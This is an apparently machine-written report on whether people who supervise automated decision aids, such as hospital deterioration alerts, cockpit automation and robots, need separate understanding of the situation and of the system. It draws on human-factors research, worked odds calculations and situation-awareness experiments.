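# Understanding the Situation and Understanding the System: Two Requirements for People Who Supervise Automated Decision Aids

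## What the supervisor of a decision aid has to understand

A decision aid is software that classifies, predicts or recommends, and leaves a person to accept, reject or interrupt the result. Hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse and to mark suspected bleeding on brain scans. Air defence crews use them to choose which unit should fire at which threat. The supervisor is the person who watches the software and is responsible for catching its errors.

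Supervising a decision aid seems to require two kinds of knowledge. The supervisor has to understand the situation, such as what is wrong with a patient or what an object on the radar is. The supervisor also has to understand the machine, including what it is doing, where its data came from, how often it is right in conditions like the present ones, and why it produced a particular result. If learning one brings the other with it, an organisation can train or test for either alone. Otherwise, a supervisor can be expert in one and know little about the other, and a test of only one will not reveal the difference.

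### Doing a task and supervising it

Someone who does a task by hand acts directly and sees the result, whereas a supervisor acts indirectly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, describes people who monitor and control a computer, which in turn directs the process. Much of what these people learn about the process also comes through the computer.

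Hawley and colleagues reproduce engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of how much the computer does. At step one the person does everything. At step two the computer offers a full set of possible actions, at step three it narrows them to a few, and at step four it suggests one. At step five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step six it gives the person a limited time to veto. From step seven upwards the computer acts first and reports afterwards, if at all. Decision aids operate at steps two to six, where a person can still stop the action before it happens.

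The work left to the supervisor is still difficult. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2023) describes how, as automation takes on more functions and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over when they must. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop".

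*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Intervening, it adds, requires both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. Its framework also lists the task and the AI system as different components of any workplace. In the paper's hospital example, the task is to find an acute haemorrhage on a head scan and give a diagnosis. The AI system is the tool that highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability to them, and it has its own failure modes. A radiologist could know a great deal about haemorrhage and almost nothing about the tool. However, the framework describes workplaces and does not establish that people's knowledge is divided in the same way.

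### Situation understanding

Situation understanding means knowing accurately which things and events are present in the real world, where and when they occur, what they mean and what comes next. The idea comes from Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review by a US expert committee, divides that definition into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

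The day after a patient's bowel operation, a nurse notices that the patient is breathing faster and has cold skin. This is perception. Comprehension is connecting those signs with the operation and suspecting internal bleeding. Projection is expecting the patient's blood pressure to fall within hours unless somebody treats the cause. Perception does not guarantee the other two, since a student could record every reading correctly and see no pattern in them.

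Authors disagree about whether the situation includes the machine. The National Academies committee writes of people's situation awareness "of AI systems", meaning awareness of the system's status, its current and projected performance and the information it holds. In this report, situation understanding covers only the patient, the aircraft or the road. This narrower meaning is necessary because if the situation included the machine, anyone who misunderstood the machine would by definition misunderstand the situation. No evidence could then help settle whether someone can understand the situation while misunderstanding the machine.

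This kind of awareness probably affects performance. The committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of domains, in which situation awareness predicted performance. Endsley also summarises a separate meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it, so a nurse's confidence is weak evidence that the nurse understands the situation.

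### System understanding

System understanding is an accurate grasp of the machine. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* reproduces a NATO research team's list of six dimensions of human control, with separate entries for situation understanding and system understanding. The entry on system understanding includes the system's state, the rationale for its recommendations, and the provenance, quality and accuracy of its information.

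The machine's current state, or mode, is what it is doing now and under which settings. A crew operating the Patriot air defence system, for example, can switch it from semi-automatic to automatic, and must then respond differently to the same display. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the machine will do in it. With simpler software, the supervisor may only need to know whether the program is still running and receiving data.

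Data provenance covers where the data behind an output came from, when they were collected, and what happened to them afterwards. It is easy to misjudge because a new output can be based on old data. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) studied warning scores at a large hospital in Tennessee. The hospital's commercial score, the Epic Deterioration Index, updates every 15 minutes, but the vital signs and laboratory results that feed such scores often enter the record late or inconsistently. A score time-stamped one minute ago may therefore reflect the patient's condition several hours earlier.

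A supervisor has to know how accurate the aid is in the conditions where it is being used, since a figure from a brochure or another hospital may not apply there. Arvelo and colleagues note that the reported performance of warning scores varies widely between institutions. In their own data, deterioration followed within 12 hours in fewer than 4 of every 100 cases in which the Epic index was 60 or higher. The index had reached that level in only about 17 of every 100 cases in which deterioration came within 12 hours. A nurse would be badly wrong to treat a high score as a near-certain forecast of deterioration or a low score as an all-clear.

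The rationale is the set of reasons for a recommendation, whether the machine displays them or the supervisor works them out. Some decision aids make the rationale easy to find. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* (2024) explains that traditional warning scores give each vital sign points according to how abnormal it is and add up the points. A nurse can therefore see which sign raised the total most, and can also learn what the score leaves out. NEWS2, the standard British score, does not include age, frailty or laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026). The rationale is harder to find in systems that learn patterns from data. Endsley writes that even the developers of these systems often do not know which features of a situation the system uses.

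A supervisor can also understand one of these four parts without understanding another. A nurse, for example, might know which vital sign triggered an alert but not know that the reading was five hours old.

Designers try to help supervisors understand a system through transparency, which means displaying the machine's state, reasoning, confidence or expected actions. The National Academies committee distinguishes real-time displays from explanations, which give the reasons for an output afterward and take time to absorb. Neither form guarantees understanding, because the supervisor may not read what is on the screen or may misread it.

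Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call errors of omission and commission. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong advice.

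### A hospital alert

Suppose a ward's software combines vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score and shows a red banner when the score crosses a threshold. At ten in the evening, a banner reading "deteriorating" appears for the patient who had the bowel operation. In many real hospitals, the protocol would require the nurse to call a doctor, but in this example the nurse decides. An unnecessary call takes the doctor away from someone else, and the patient may die if the nurse doesn't make a call that was needed.

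A nurse who understands both the patient and the alert is in the best position to respond. At the bedside she finds the patient grey, restless and breathing fast, and she suspects bleeding. She also knows that pain often sets off this alert after surgery, so she checks the readings that triggered it. They are ten minutes old and match what she has just seen, so she calls the doctor. This can still end badly, because the doctor may be in theatre with another patient or an early bleed may look like something else. Her understanding does not give her the control that Gaube and colleagues list alongside it.

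Suppose now that the patient is well and the nurse knows it, because she has just spent ten minutes with him and he is warm, comfortable and talking. She understands the patient but not the alert, because she does not know that the banner is based on a low blood pressure from the recovery room that a colleague entered hours late. If she assumes that the software has detected something she cannot see, she overrules her correct judgement and calls the doctor unnecessarily, which is an error of commission. If she dismisses the banner because "it is always wrong", she is right tonight by luck. The same reasoning would lead her to dismiss tomorrow's banner, which may be based on a blood result she has not seen.

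Her ignorance can also lead to an error of omission. Suppose that on another night she sees that a patient is confused and failing, but no banner appears because the software has no input for confusion. She commits this error if she takes the missing banner as reassurance and waits. In practice, nurses often notice trouble first. Arvelo and colleagues list changes in mental status, agitation and difficulty speaking among the bedside signs that staff do not consistently record and that warning scores rarely include. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) report that hospital warning systems often include the nurse's worry as a ground for seeking help when other clinical markers show no deterioration.

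The third nurse has the opposite gap. He helped to introduce the software, so he knows which inputs it uses, how old tonight's readings are, and that most of its alerts on this ward are false. But he is covering for a colleague and has not seen the patient. He reasons that the banner is probably another false alarm and finishes his medicine round while the patient bleeds. Everything he believes about the software is true, but he can only use it to judge how often patients with such a banner deteriorate, not whether this patient is one of them. If he does call the doctor, he can read out the score but cannot answer any of the doctor's questions.

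A nurse who understands neither the situation nor the system can only obey or ignore alerts out of habit, so the patient's outcome depends on whether the habit happens to suit the case. Both habits probably exist. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 26.8% as tending to over-trust AI alerts, 32.2% as resisting them, and 41.0% as in between. The nurses reported these attitudes themselves, and a nurse may have good reasons to distrust an alert, so the percentages don't show how many nurses lack understanding.

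Any of these nurses might make the right decision, so a researcher cannot tell from a good outcome which kind of understanding produced it, or whether either did. The researcher has to ask what the nurse knew.

In the second case, the nurse still needs to understand the alert because her knowledge of the patient, like any real supervisor's knowledge of a situation, is incomplete and uncertain. The alert is further evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on where it came from and how often such alerts are right. If she understood the patient completely and with certainty, she would not need to understand the alert, but she would also have no use for the software. Understanding the system is therefore most useful to supervisors whose understanding of the situation has gaps.

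### What "separate" means

The claim under test is that understanding the situation and understanding the system are separate requirements, meaning that a supervisor can have either one without the other, and that improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

These call for different evidence. For the first, a researcher can measure both kinds of understanding in each person and look for people who have one without the other. For the second, the researcher has to change something, such as the training or the display, and see whether a gain in one kind brings a gain in the other. The invented ward provides neither kind of evidence. It shows that the four combinations make sense, but not whether they occur in practice or how often.

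Understanding the situation and understanding the system are separate requirements, but each can affect the other. A nurse who opens the alert to see what triggered it may also learn the patient's latest breathing rate, and one who finds the patient well has learned something about the alert. But time spent studying the screen is time away from the bedside, so improving one kind of understanding can reduce the other. Automation bias can weaken both. Kahn and colleagues write that people under its influence tend to become less vigilant about the system and about the task it performs.

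One clear case in which one kind of understanding rose and the other did not would be enough to show that the two need not rise together. But that case would be little help to a hospital deciding how to train its nurses if the two rose together everywhere else. It is harder to establish how far they diverge in practice, and in what kinds of work.

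## Theory: how the distinction is drawn and why it might hold

Researchers have disagreed about whether the situation includes the machine since at least 1988. Endsley's definition of situation awareness from that year covers elements in the environment and does not mention automation. In the same year, Harwood, Barnett and Wickens divided a pilot's knowledge into where, what, who and when. *A Theory of Situation Assessment* reproduces their definition, in which "who" includes knowing whether the pilot or an automated system is in charge. A pilot who has lost track of whether the autopilot is in charge clearly lacks situation awareness by their definition, but only arguably by Endsley's.

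### Mode error and mode awareness

A mode error happens when someone takes an action that suits one mode of a device while the device is in another. In some text editors, for example, pressing "x" types an "x" in one mode and deletes a character in another. In a chapter of the conference proceedings *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods point out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects. The original research on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts.

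Sarter and Woods thought this idea was too narrow for modern cockpits. Early automation had few modes, displayed them in one place and changed mode only when the operator instructed it to. A flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude and spreads its mode indications over several displays. It can also change mode without an instruction, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, so a pilot can make an error without doing anything.

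They thought pilots needed mode awareness. They repeat a remark by the researcher Earl Wiener that pilots on highly automated flight decks most often ask what the machine is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. A pilot may know exactly where the aircraft is and still have to ask all three questions.

Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. By their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already programmed. At that point, the selection also put the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the automation controls speed by pitching the nose up or down and ignores programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer what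 the pilot knew from what he did, which is a weak basis for saying which kind of understanding he lacked.

Their simulator study is better evidence. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events chosen to test how well the pilots understood the automation, and they questioned the pilots during quiet phases and afterwards. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation without error, and one of those four said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. In a later event, air traffic control told the pilots to break off an automatic approach to avoid a collision. Fourteen pilots mistakenly believed that at least one inappropriate way of disengaging it was correct.

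These pilots presumably knew that they were on a runway and had to stop, so the study comes close to finding people who understood the situation but not the system. However, its questions were about the automation, not the aircraft's surroundings, so the results do not show how many pilots understood one but not the other.

In the debriefing, 15% of the pilots who had missed the automatic throttle could describe the active settings correctly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when it matters. These pilots would have passed a written exam on the automation. System understanding therefore has to include using the knowledge during the task, which makes it harder to teach and test. Pilots with little experience of these cockpits often limited what they had to know about the automation by using one familiar mode for almost everything, even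 when another would have worked better.

### Where later authors put the machine

Christopher Wickens's *Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation* (2002) divides situation awareness into spatial awareness, system awareness (knowledge of the machine) and task awareness. Wickens links spatial awareness to the design of instruments, system awareness to keeping pilots informed of what the automation has done, and task awareness to deciding which job needs attention now. These separate problems give designers a good reason to distinguish the three, but they do not show that a pilot can be strong in one and weak in another, since a better display might improve them all.

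Endsley later adopted a similar division in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023). Taskwork awareness concerns the work itself, such as the patient or the road. Agent awareness concerns the AI system's behaviour and reliability, and teamwork awareness concerns how the person and the system coordinate. She also separates awareness from the mental model, which is a person's lasting understanding of how a machine works. A nurse may know from her mental model that pain often sets off an alert after surgery, but she needs current information to know that tonight's blood pressure reading is five hours old.

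*Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a National Academies committee's review, describes three things that people working with AI must keep track of: the task environment, their teammates and themselves. It puts the AI's reliability in a given situation under teammates. Less obviously, it puts the automation's current mode under the task environment, together with goals, plans and assignments, because people and AI systems may exchange jobs during the work, which makes who is doing what one of the changing facts of the task. Under this scheme, a pilot who misreads the mode has misunderstood the task and a pilot who overestimates the autopilot has misunderstood a teammate, though both lack system understanding. The committee does not keep strictly to this division, since its research recommendations list the AI's status, the validity of its data, its confidence and its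 projected actions together as things a person should know about the AI.

Sanneman and Shah's *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) treats awareness of the AI's behaviour as a subset of awareness of the whole situation. It focuses mainly on what an explanation has to convey and, like an earlier model of agent transparency, follows Endsley's three levels. An explanation at the level of perception covers what the system did and which inputs it had. At the level of comprehension it covers why the system did that, and at the level of projection it covers what the system will do next or would do if the circumstances changed.

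For a hospital alert, this would mean telling the nurse which readings the alert was based on, that falling blood pressure contributed most, and that the alert would clear if a new reading came back normal. All of this is useful, but a nurse could receive a full explanation at every level and still not know how often such alerts are right, or how far to believe this one.

Much of this disagreement is about classification. Even if awareness of the machine is part of situation awareness, a person can lack that part and have the rest. The more important question is whether a supervisor who is weak in one kind of understanding can make up for it with the other.

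### Epistemic access

Recent work on human oversight often puts both kinds of knowledge under a single condition. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power, meaning an available action that would make a difference; self-control; intentions that fit the role; and epistemic access, defined as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They draw on accounts of moral responsibility, which commonly require that a person had some influence over an event, knew enough about it and acted freely.

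Their examples of epistemic access mix the two kinds of understanding. An overseer needs to know what the system is doing and what state it is in, but also what risks exist and which effects of an intervention would be best. The word "sufficient" allows an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects, provided she knows enough to achieve her objectives.

Sterz and colleagues list both domain expertise and an understandable system as improving epistemic access. They expect a physician with more expertise in diagnosing a disease to know better when a system's diagnosis is wrong. Such a physician might catch many errors while knowing little about the software. This challenges the idea of two requirements, because it suggests that a supervisor needs enough knowledge overall, and that the balance between knowledge of the situation and knowledge of the system matters less.

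Papers that build on this account describe epistemic access differently. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes it as knowledge of the AI system and of the consequences of intervening, and leaves out the situation in which the system is used, such as the patient's condition or the state of the road. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) keeps the wider phrase "decision situation" and counts the system and its state as part of it. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of Sterz's co-authors, list both awareness of the operational environment and awareness of system states. The choice of description could affect training. A hospital that followed the first, narrower one would teach its overseers about the software and might assume that they already understood the patients.

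### The odds calculation

Probability theory gives a way to work out when one kind of knowledge can replace the other. Suppose an alert appears and a nurse wants to know how likely it is that the patient is deteriorating. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when the probabilities are written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

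A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the odds before the nurse takes the alert into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an alert occurs when a patient is deteriorating than when a patient is not.

The nurse bases the prior on the situation, including what kind of patient this is, what operation he had and how he looks. She bases the likelihood ratio on her knowledge of the software. She can't get either kind of knowledge from the other. For example, she can see that a patient is grey and restless without knowing how often the software raises false alarms.

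Suppose an alert appears for 95% of patients who are deteriorating and 5% of those who are not, so its likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Suppose also that a patient with no worrying signs has a 1% probability of deteriorating before the alert is considered. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 19 gives 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such patients, 100 are deteriorating, and 95 of them have an alert. Of the other 9,900, 495 also have one, so 95 of the 590 patients with alerts, or 16%, are deteriorating.

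Now suppose a patient has cold skin and is restless, two signs the alert doesn't use. If these signs put the prior at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, the same alert raises it to 89%.

Suppose next that the hospital changes the data feed from its monitors. The alert still appears for 95% of deteriorating patients, but now also appears for 40% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 2.4, although the banner looks the same.

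| Chance before the alert | After an alert, original feed | After an alert, changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 30% | 89% | 50% |

Mistakes about the patient or the machine produce wrong estimates, but not always wrong decisions. Suppose the nurse calls a doctor whenever the chance of deterioration is above 10%. If she does not know about the changed feed, she will think a patient with no worrying signs has a 16% chance of deteriorating when the true figure is 2%, and she will make an unnecessary call. She will put the restless patient's chance at 89% when the true figure is 50%, but she would call in either case, so her mistake does no harm that night. A colleague who knows about the changed feed but has not looked at the restless patient will start from 1% and arrive at 2%, so he will not call, although the true figure is 50%.

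Sterz and colleagues' single condition is a fair description when the evidence behind one kind of understanding is almost conclusive, because that understanding can then replace the other. By the same calculation, if the bedside signs are so clear that the prior is already 95%, an alert raises it above 97% with either feed, and the nurse hardly needs to know which feed is in use. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise even a 1% prior to 91%, and the nurse could rely on it with little knowledge of the patient. Between these extremes the nurse needs both kinds of understanding. Hospitals probably use alerts mostly in these intermediate cases, because there is less reason to buy software for patients whose condition is already obvious.

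The absence of an alert is evidence too. With the original feed, a patient with a 30% prior and no banner has only about a 2% chance of deteriorating. But if the software has stopped receiving data, it cannot produce a banner for anyone, so the chance is still 30%. To tell these cases apart, the nurse has to know whether the software is working.

Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to step in. Their signal is a risk or a fault in the AI system's behaviour, whereas the signal in the odds calculation is the patient's decline. For a single alert, deciding whether the system is wrong means deciding whether the patient is deteriorating, because the alert is false exactly when the patient is not. Knowledge of the software alone therefore cannot show that tonight's alert is false, since even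 a faulty sensor may set off an alert for a patient who happens to be bleeding.

This argument establishes a logical separation, since neither the prior nor the likelihood ratio determines the other. It does not describe how nurses think, and few of them multiply odds at the bedside. The likelihood ratio also depends on the patient as well as the machine. If pain after surgery often triggers the alert, the ratio is lower for surgical patients than for others, so the nurse has to know that the patient has had surgery to choose the right figure.

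### Counting the same reading twice

Multiplying by the likelihood ratio is valid only if the alert gives the nurse new information, so the source of the data matters even when the data are recent and correct.

In the earlier example, the patient with no worrying signs and the original alert had a 16% chance of deteriorating, or odds of 19 to 99. The nurse now opens the chart and finds a low blood pressure reading. If such a reading is ten times as common in deteriorating patients as in others, she multiplies the odds by 10, gets 190 to 99, and concludes that the chance is 66%.

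She is right if the alert did not use blood pressure and the reading is otherwise independent of it. But if the alert did use this reading, and had already extracted all the relevant information from it, then the reading is part of the reason the banner appeared and the chance is still 16%. She has gone from thinking that the patient is probably fine to thinking that he is probably deteriorating, without any new evidence. Her knowledge of the patient and her figure for the alert's overall accuracy are both correct, but she doesn't know which inputs the alert uses. Researchers have looked for the same kind of double counting among radiologists who read scans with the help of AI.

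The 89% figure for the restless patient depends on the same condition, which holds because the alert did not use cold skin or restlessness. If the nurse had based her 30% on a fast breathing rate that the software also used, 89% would be too high. In practice, even separate signs are somewhat related. Bleeding can cause both cold skin and low blood pressure, so a nurse who treats them as unrelated will usually be a little overconfident.

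The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), another chapter of the same review, notes that Endsley and Wickens both see value in displaying the raw data that a system uses in its assessments. The chapter's reason is that people can then understand the system's limits and biases. Another reason is to avoid double counting, and a simple list of inputs and times would be enough for that. The chapter also notes that the data themselves can be uncertain because they are missing, late, ambiguous or conflicting, or because they come from an unreliable sensor. Any of these problems can change how much an alert should be trusted, even though the alert looks the same.

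### The machine as part of the situation

One could accept all of this arithmetic and still deny that there are two requirements. The alert exists on the ward, just as the patient does. If awareness of the AI is a subset of awareness of the situation, as Sanneman and Shah propose, then a nurse who misunderstands the alert misunderstands the situation, and there is one requirement with several parts.

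This is a fair point about words, but the practical problem remains. Someone can know a city well and know nothing about its sewers, even though the sewers are part of the city. A hospital would still have to ask whether teaching nurses about patients also teaches them about the alert.

The objection is stronger when the machine acts on the world, because predicting what happens next then includes predicting what the machine will do. The Bangalore pilot could not have predicted the aircraft's descent correctly without knowing that it was in open descent, so misunderstanding the system meant failing at projection. The objection is weaker when software only advises, because the banner does not itself change how fast the patient bleeds and can affect him only through what the staff do.

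Step six of Sheridan's ten-step scale is the first at which the computer acts without approval, unless a person vetoes the action in time. A supervisor who does not know that the time for a veto has started running cannot predict what will happen, however well she understands the target. Understanding the situation is therefore probably easiest to separate from understanding the system at steps two to five, where nothing happens until a person acts or approves.

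### Seeing the world only through the machine

Some supervisors cannot observe the situation directly. An air defence crew, for example, may know an approaching aircraft only as a symbol on a screen. Misunderstanding the system can then lead the crew to misunderstand the situation, so it may seem pointless to ask whether they understand one without the other.

A screen usually shows more than the machine's conclusion. It may display an object's speed, height and heading as well as the label "missile", and an operator who reads the measurements may find that they do not fit the label. The operator can therefore check the classification independently, but not the sensor. If one faulty radar supplies both the measurements and the label, they can agree and both be wrong.

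In the odds calculation, a crew with no other source of information has only a general prior, such as how often missiles appear in that place and at that time. Everything they know about this particular object depends on how well they can judge the machine's output. The prior and the likelihood ratio are still different quantities, but the crew cannot understand the object well without understanding the system well. For work of this kind, then, the claim that a supervisor can have either understanding without the other holds in only one direction. An engineer may know the radar perfectly without having seen what is on its screen tonight.

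The same problem can arise even when a supervisor can look at the case directly. Sterz and colleagues describe a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to information that fits it. Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, writes that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it. A nurse who has seen the banner may find a slightly pale patient more worrying than she otherwise would. If she settles on a 30% chance partly because of the banner and then multiplies by 19, she has counted the banner twice, even though the software and her own examination shared no inputs.

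Sterz and colleagues describe two ways of reducing this effect. An organisation can make people think about a case for some time before they decide, which partly counters anchoring but makes the system less popular with its users. Or it can withhold the output until the person has reached a judgement. Both take time, and withholding the output helps only if the person has some other way of examining the case, so it suits a radiologist who can read the scan first but would be of little use to the air defence crew.

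### Opaque models and track records

The remaining objection is that supervisors should understand the system but may not be able to. Early rule-based medical AI, such as MYCIN, could display the chain of rules behind a conclusion. According to the National Academies committee, these traces improved trust and gave people some insight into the reasoning, but they were not very satisfactory explanations. Models that learn from data have no such readable rules. Endsley writes that users have to build their own picture of such a model through experience, and that this picture is often incorrect and can go out of date because the model may change without their noticing.

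Some recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on automation. The National Academies committee cites research in which this happened even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information.

If the rationale is inaccessible, a supervisor may have to rely on the system's track record. This may be enough for a single decision, because the odds calculation depends on how often the alert appears for patients who are deteriorating and for those who are not, but not on why it appears. But knowing the track record is still knowing something about the system, so the objection reduces the requirement, and possibly makes it more achievable, without removing it.

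A track record may also be out of date. After the invented hospital changed its data feed, a nurse who relied on the old figures would have been far off. To judge whether a record still applies, she has to know whether the inputs, the patients or the software have changed since it was compiled. Hospitals can provide much of this information even when the model is opaque. For example, they can record which readings went into an alert, and when staff took them, without knowing how the model weighs them.

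Some changes would be easy to notice. Among 10,000 patients with a 1% prior, the changed feed would increase the number of alerts from 590 to about 4,055, a nearly sevenfold rise that any regular member of staff would see. A loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed. If the alert began to catch only half of deteriorating patients and its false alarm rate stayed at 5%, the number of alerts would fall only from 590 to 545, but the number of deteriorating patients with no alert would rise from 5 to 50. Staff would discover this only if someone followed up the patients who had no alert.

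## Experiments that measured both kinds of understanding

The odds calculation treats knowledge of the patient and knowledge of the alert as separate quantities, but people who have one might usually have the other. Few experimenters have measured both in the same people during the same task. Most have either measured only what people knew about the machine or inferred what people understood from the quality of their decisions.

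### Freezing the task

In the usual method, called the freeze probe, experimenters stop a task, blank the displays and ask the person factual questions about the moment just before. Endsley introduced the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988.

The questions come from an analysis of the task, in which the researcher lists the person's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the facts each decision depends on, then turns those facts into questions. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) did this for people who guided 20 simulated robots towards a target and around hazards. The facts included where the working robots were, which areas had become dangerous and how many robots the swarm had lost.

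Partway through the task, the researcher pauses it and blanks the screens so that the participant has to answer questions from memory. The researcher marks each answer right or wrong against the actual state of the task when it was paused, and the task resumes.

This method favours people who memorise. A nurse who knows where the software lists its inputs but has not memorised them would fail a question about them, despite being able to check them when it mattered. Even so, the freeze probe has the best record of any available method. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for most of the 38 tools it compared. It also found concerns about how practical SAGAT is to use.

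A researcher can score the two kinds of understanding separately by sorting the questions into those about the situation and those about the system, then giving each participant a total for each group. For example, "Is the patient breathing faster than an hour ago?" is about the situation, and "When did the software last receive a breathing rate?" is about the system.

Many researchers instead combine both kinds of understanding into a single score. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two simulated robot vehicles. They froze each trial five times, asked three questions about each vehicle and summed the answers into a score out of 30. Between trials, some participants watched a replay that highlighted both the hazards on the road and whether each vehicle was driving itself.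 Awareness improved most in this group, particularly among people who had started with low scores, but task performance improved no more than in the other groups. Because the replay and the score both covered the road and the automation, the result cannot show which one people came to understand better.

### Asking people how much they know

It is much easier to ask people to rate their own awareness. The most popular questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks for ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the attention the person had available, and three concern understanding, such as the quality of the information. Wattearachchi and colleagues give the formula:

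score = understanding − (demand − supply of attention)

Suppose a nurse rates each understanding item 5, each demand item 4 and each attention item 5. Her score is 15 − (12 − 20), or 23. If the next shift is busier and she rates each demand item 6, her score falls to 17, even though her understanding ratings are unchanged. None of the ten items is specific to the patient or to the software, so the score also cannot separate the two kinds of understanding, even if every rating is accurate.

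Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, examines the poor match between self-ratings and objective measures, which extends to this questionnaire. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some of the underlying studies found moderate correlations between the questionnaire and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect how confident and busy people feel. Knowing the outcome can also distort the ratings, because people who have just succeeded tend to rate their awareness more highly.

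Wattearachchi and colleagues found that the two measures did correlate among their 31 participants. But confidence can be least reliable for predictions, where a supervisor most needs it. In *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011) tested 16 fighter pilots in a combat simulation and found that they were least accurate and most overconfident when they answered questions about what would happen next.

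### Augmented-reality glasses and a robot dog

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, scored questions about a robot separately from questions about its surroundings. The team, based mainly at Duke University, filled a room about nine metres by seven with tables, chairs and boxes, and asked participants to imagine a hazardous place such as a collapsed building. A four-legged robot went ahead and scanned the tables for ones that needed a person's attention. The participant followed, worked on a word puzzle at each of those tables for 30 to 60 seconds, and then had to find the next one. A researcher steered the robot along a fixed route so that every participant faced the same events.

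Fifteen of the 30 participants, chosen at random, got their information through augmented-reality glasses. The glasses drew the robot's planned path and the participant's own route on the floor, marked the robot with a red sphere even when furniture hid it, and showed a small map in the corner of the view. The other 15 had equivalent information on a phone map. They also wore the glasses, which tracked their eyes and delivered the questions, so the narrower field of view affected both groups. Any difference in awareness should therefore come from how each display presented the information, not from how much it contained.

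The researchers froze the task three times while the participant was walking between tables. Each time they asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, one at each of Endsley's levels, which makes nine of each kind. Just before the first freeze, a remote-controlled car drove out from behind a table. The questions, in shortened form, were these:

| Level | About the surroundings | About the robot |
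|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which way was the car going? | Where was the robot in relation to you? |
| Comprehension | Was the car heading for your path? | Was the robot getting nearer or farther away? |
| Projection | Would the car pass in front of you or behind? | Could the robot hit you if you stood still? |

At the next freeze, the participant was about to reach an obstacle at head height while the robot was in the other half of the room. Before the last freeze, a researcher walked in looking at a phone. Participants had to say what the researcher was doing and which part of the room the robot would go to next.

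The main result from Qu and colleagues is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the glasses differed between questions about the robot and questions about the surroundings. For perception, the glasses multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a factor about 5.5 times as large for the robot as for the surroundings (a difference of 1.70 in log odds). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3 of every 100 such experiments (p = 0.028).

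The interaction directly tests whether the effects for the robot and the surroundings differ. That makes it better evidence than a significant effect for the robot and none for the surroundings, because two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But the advantage held only for perception, because for projection another term in the model (−1.99, p = 0.046) more than cancelled it.

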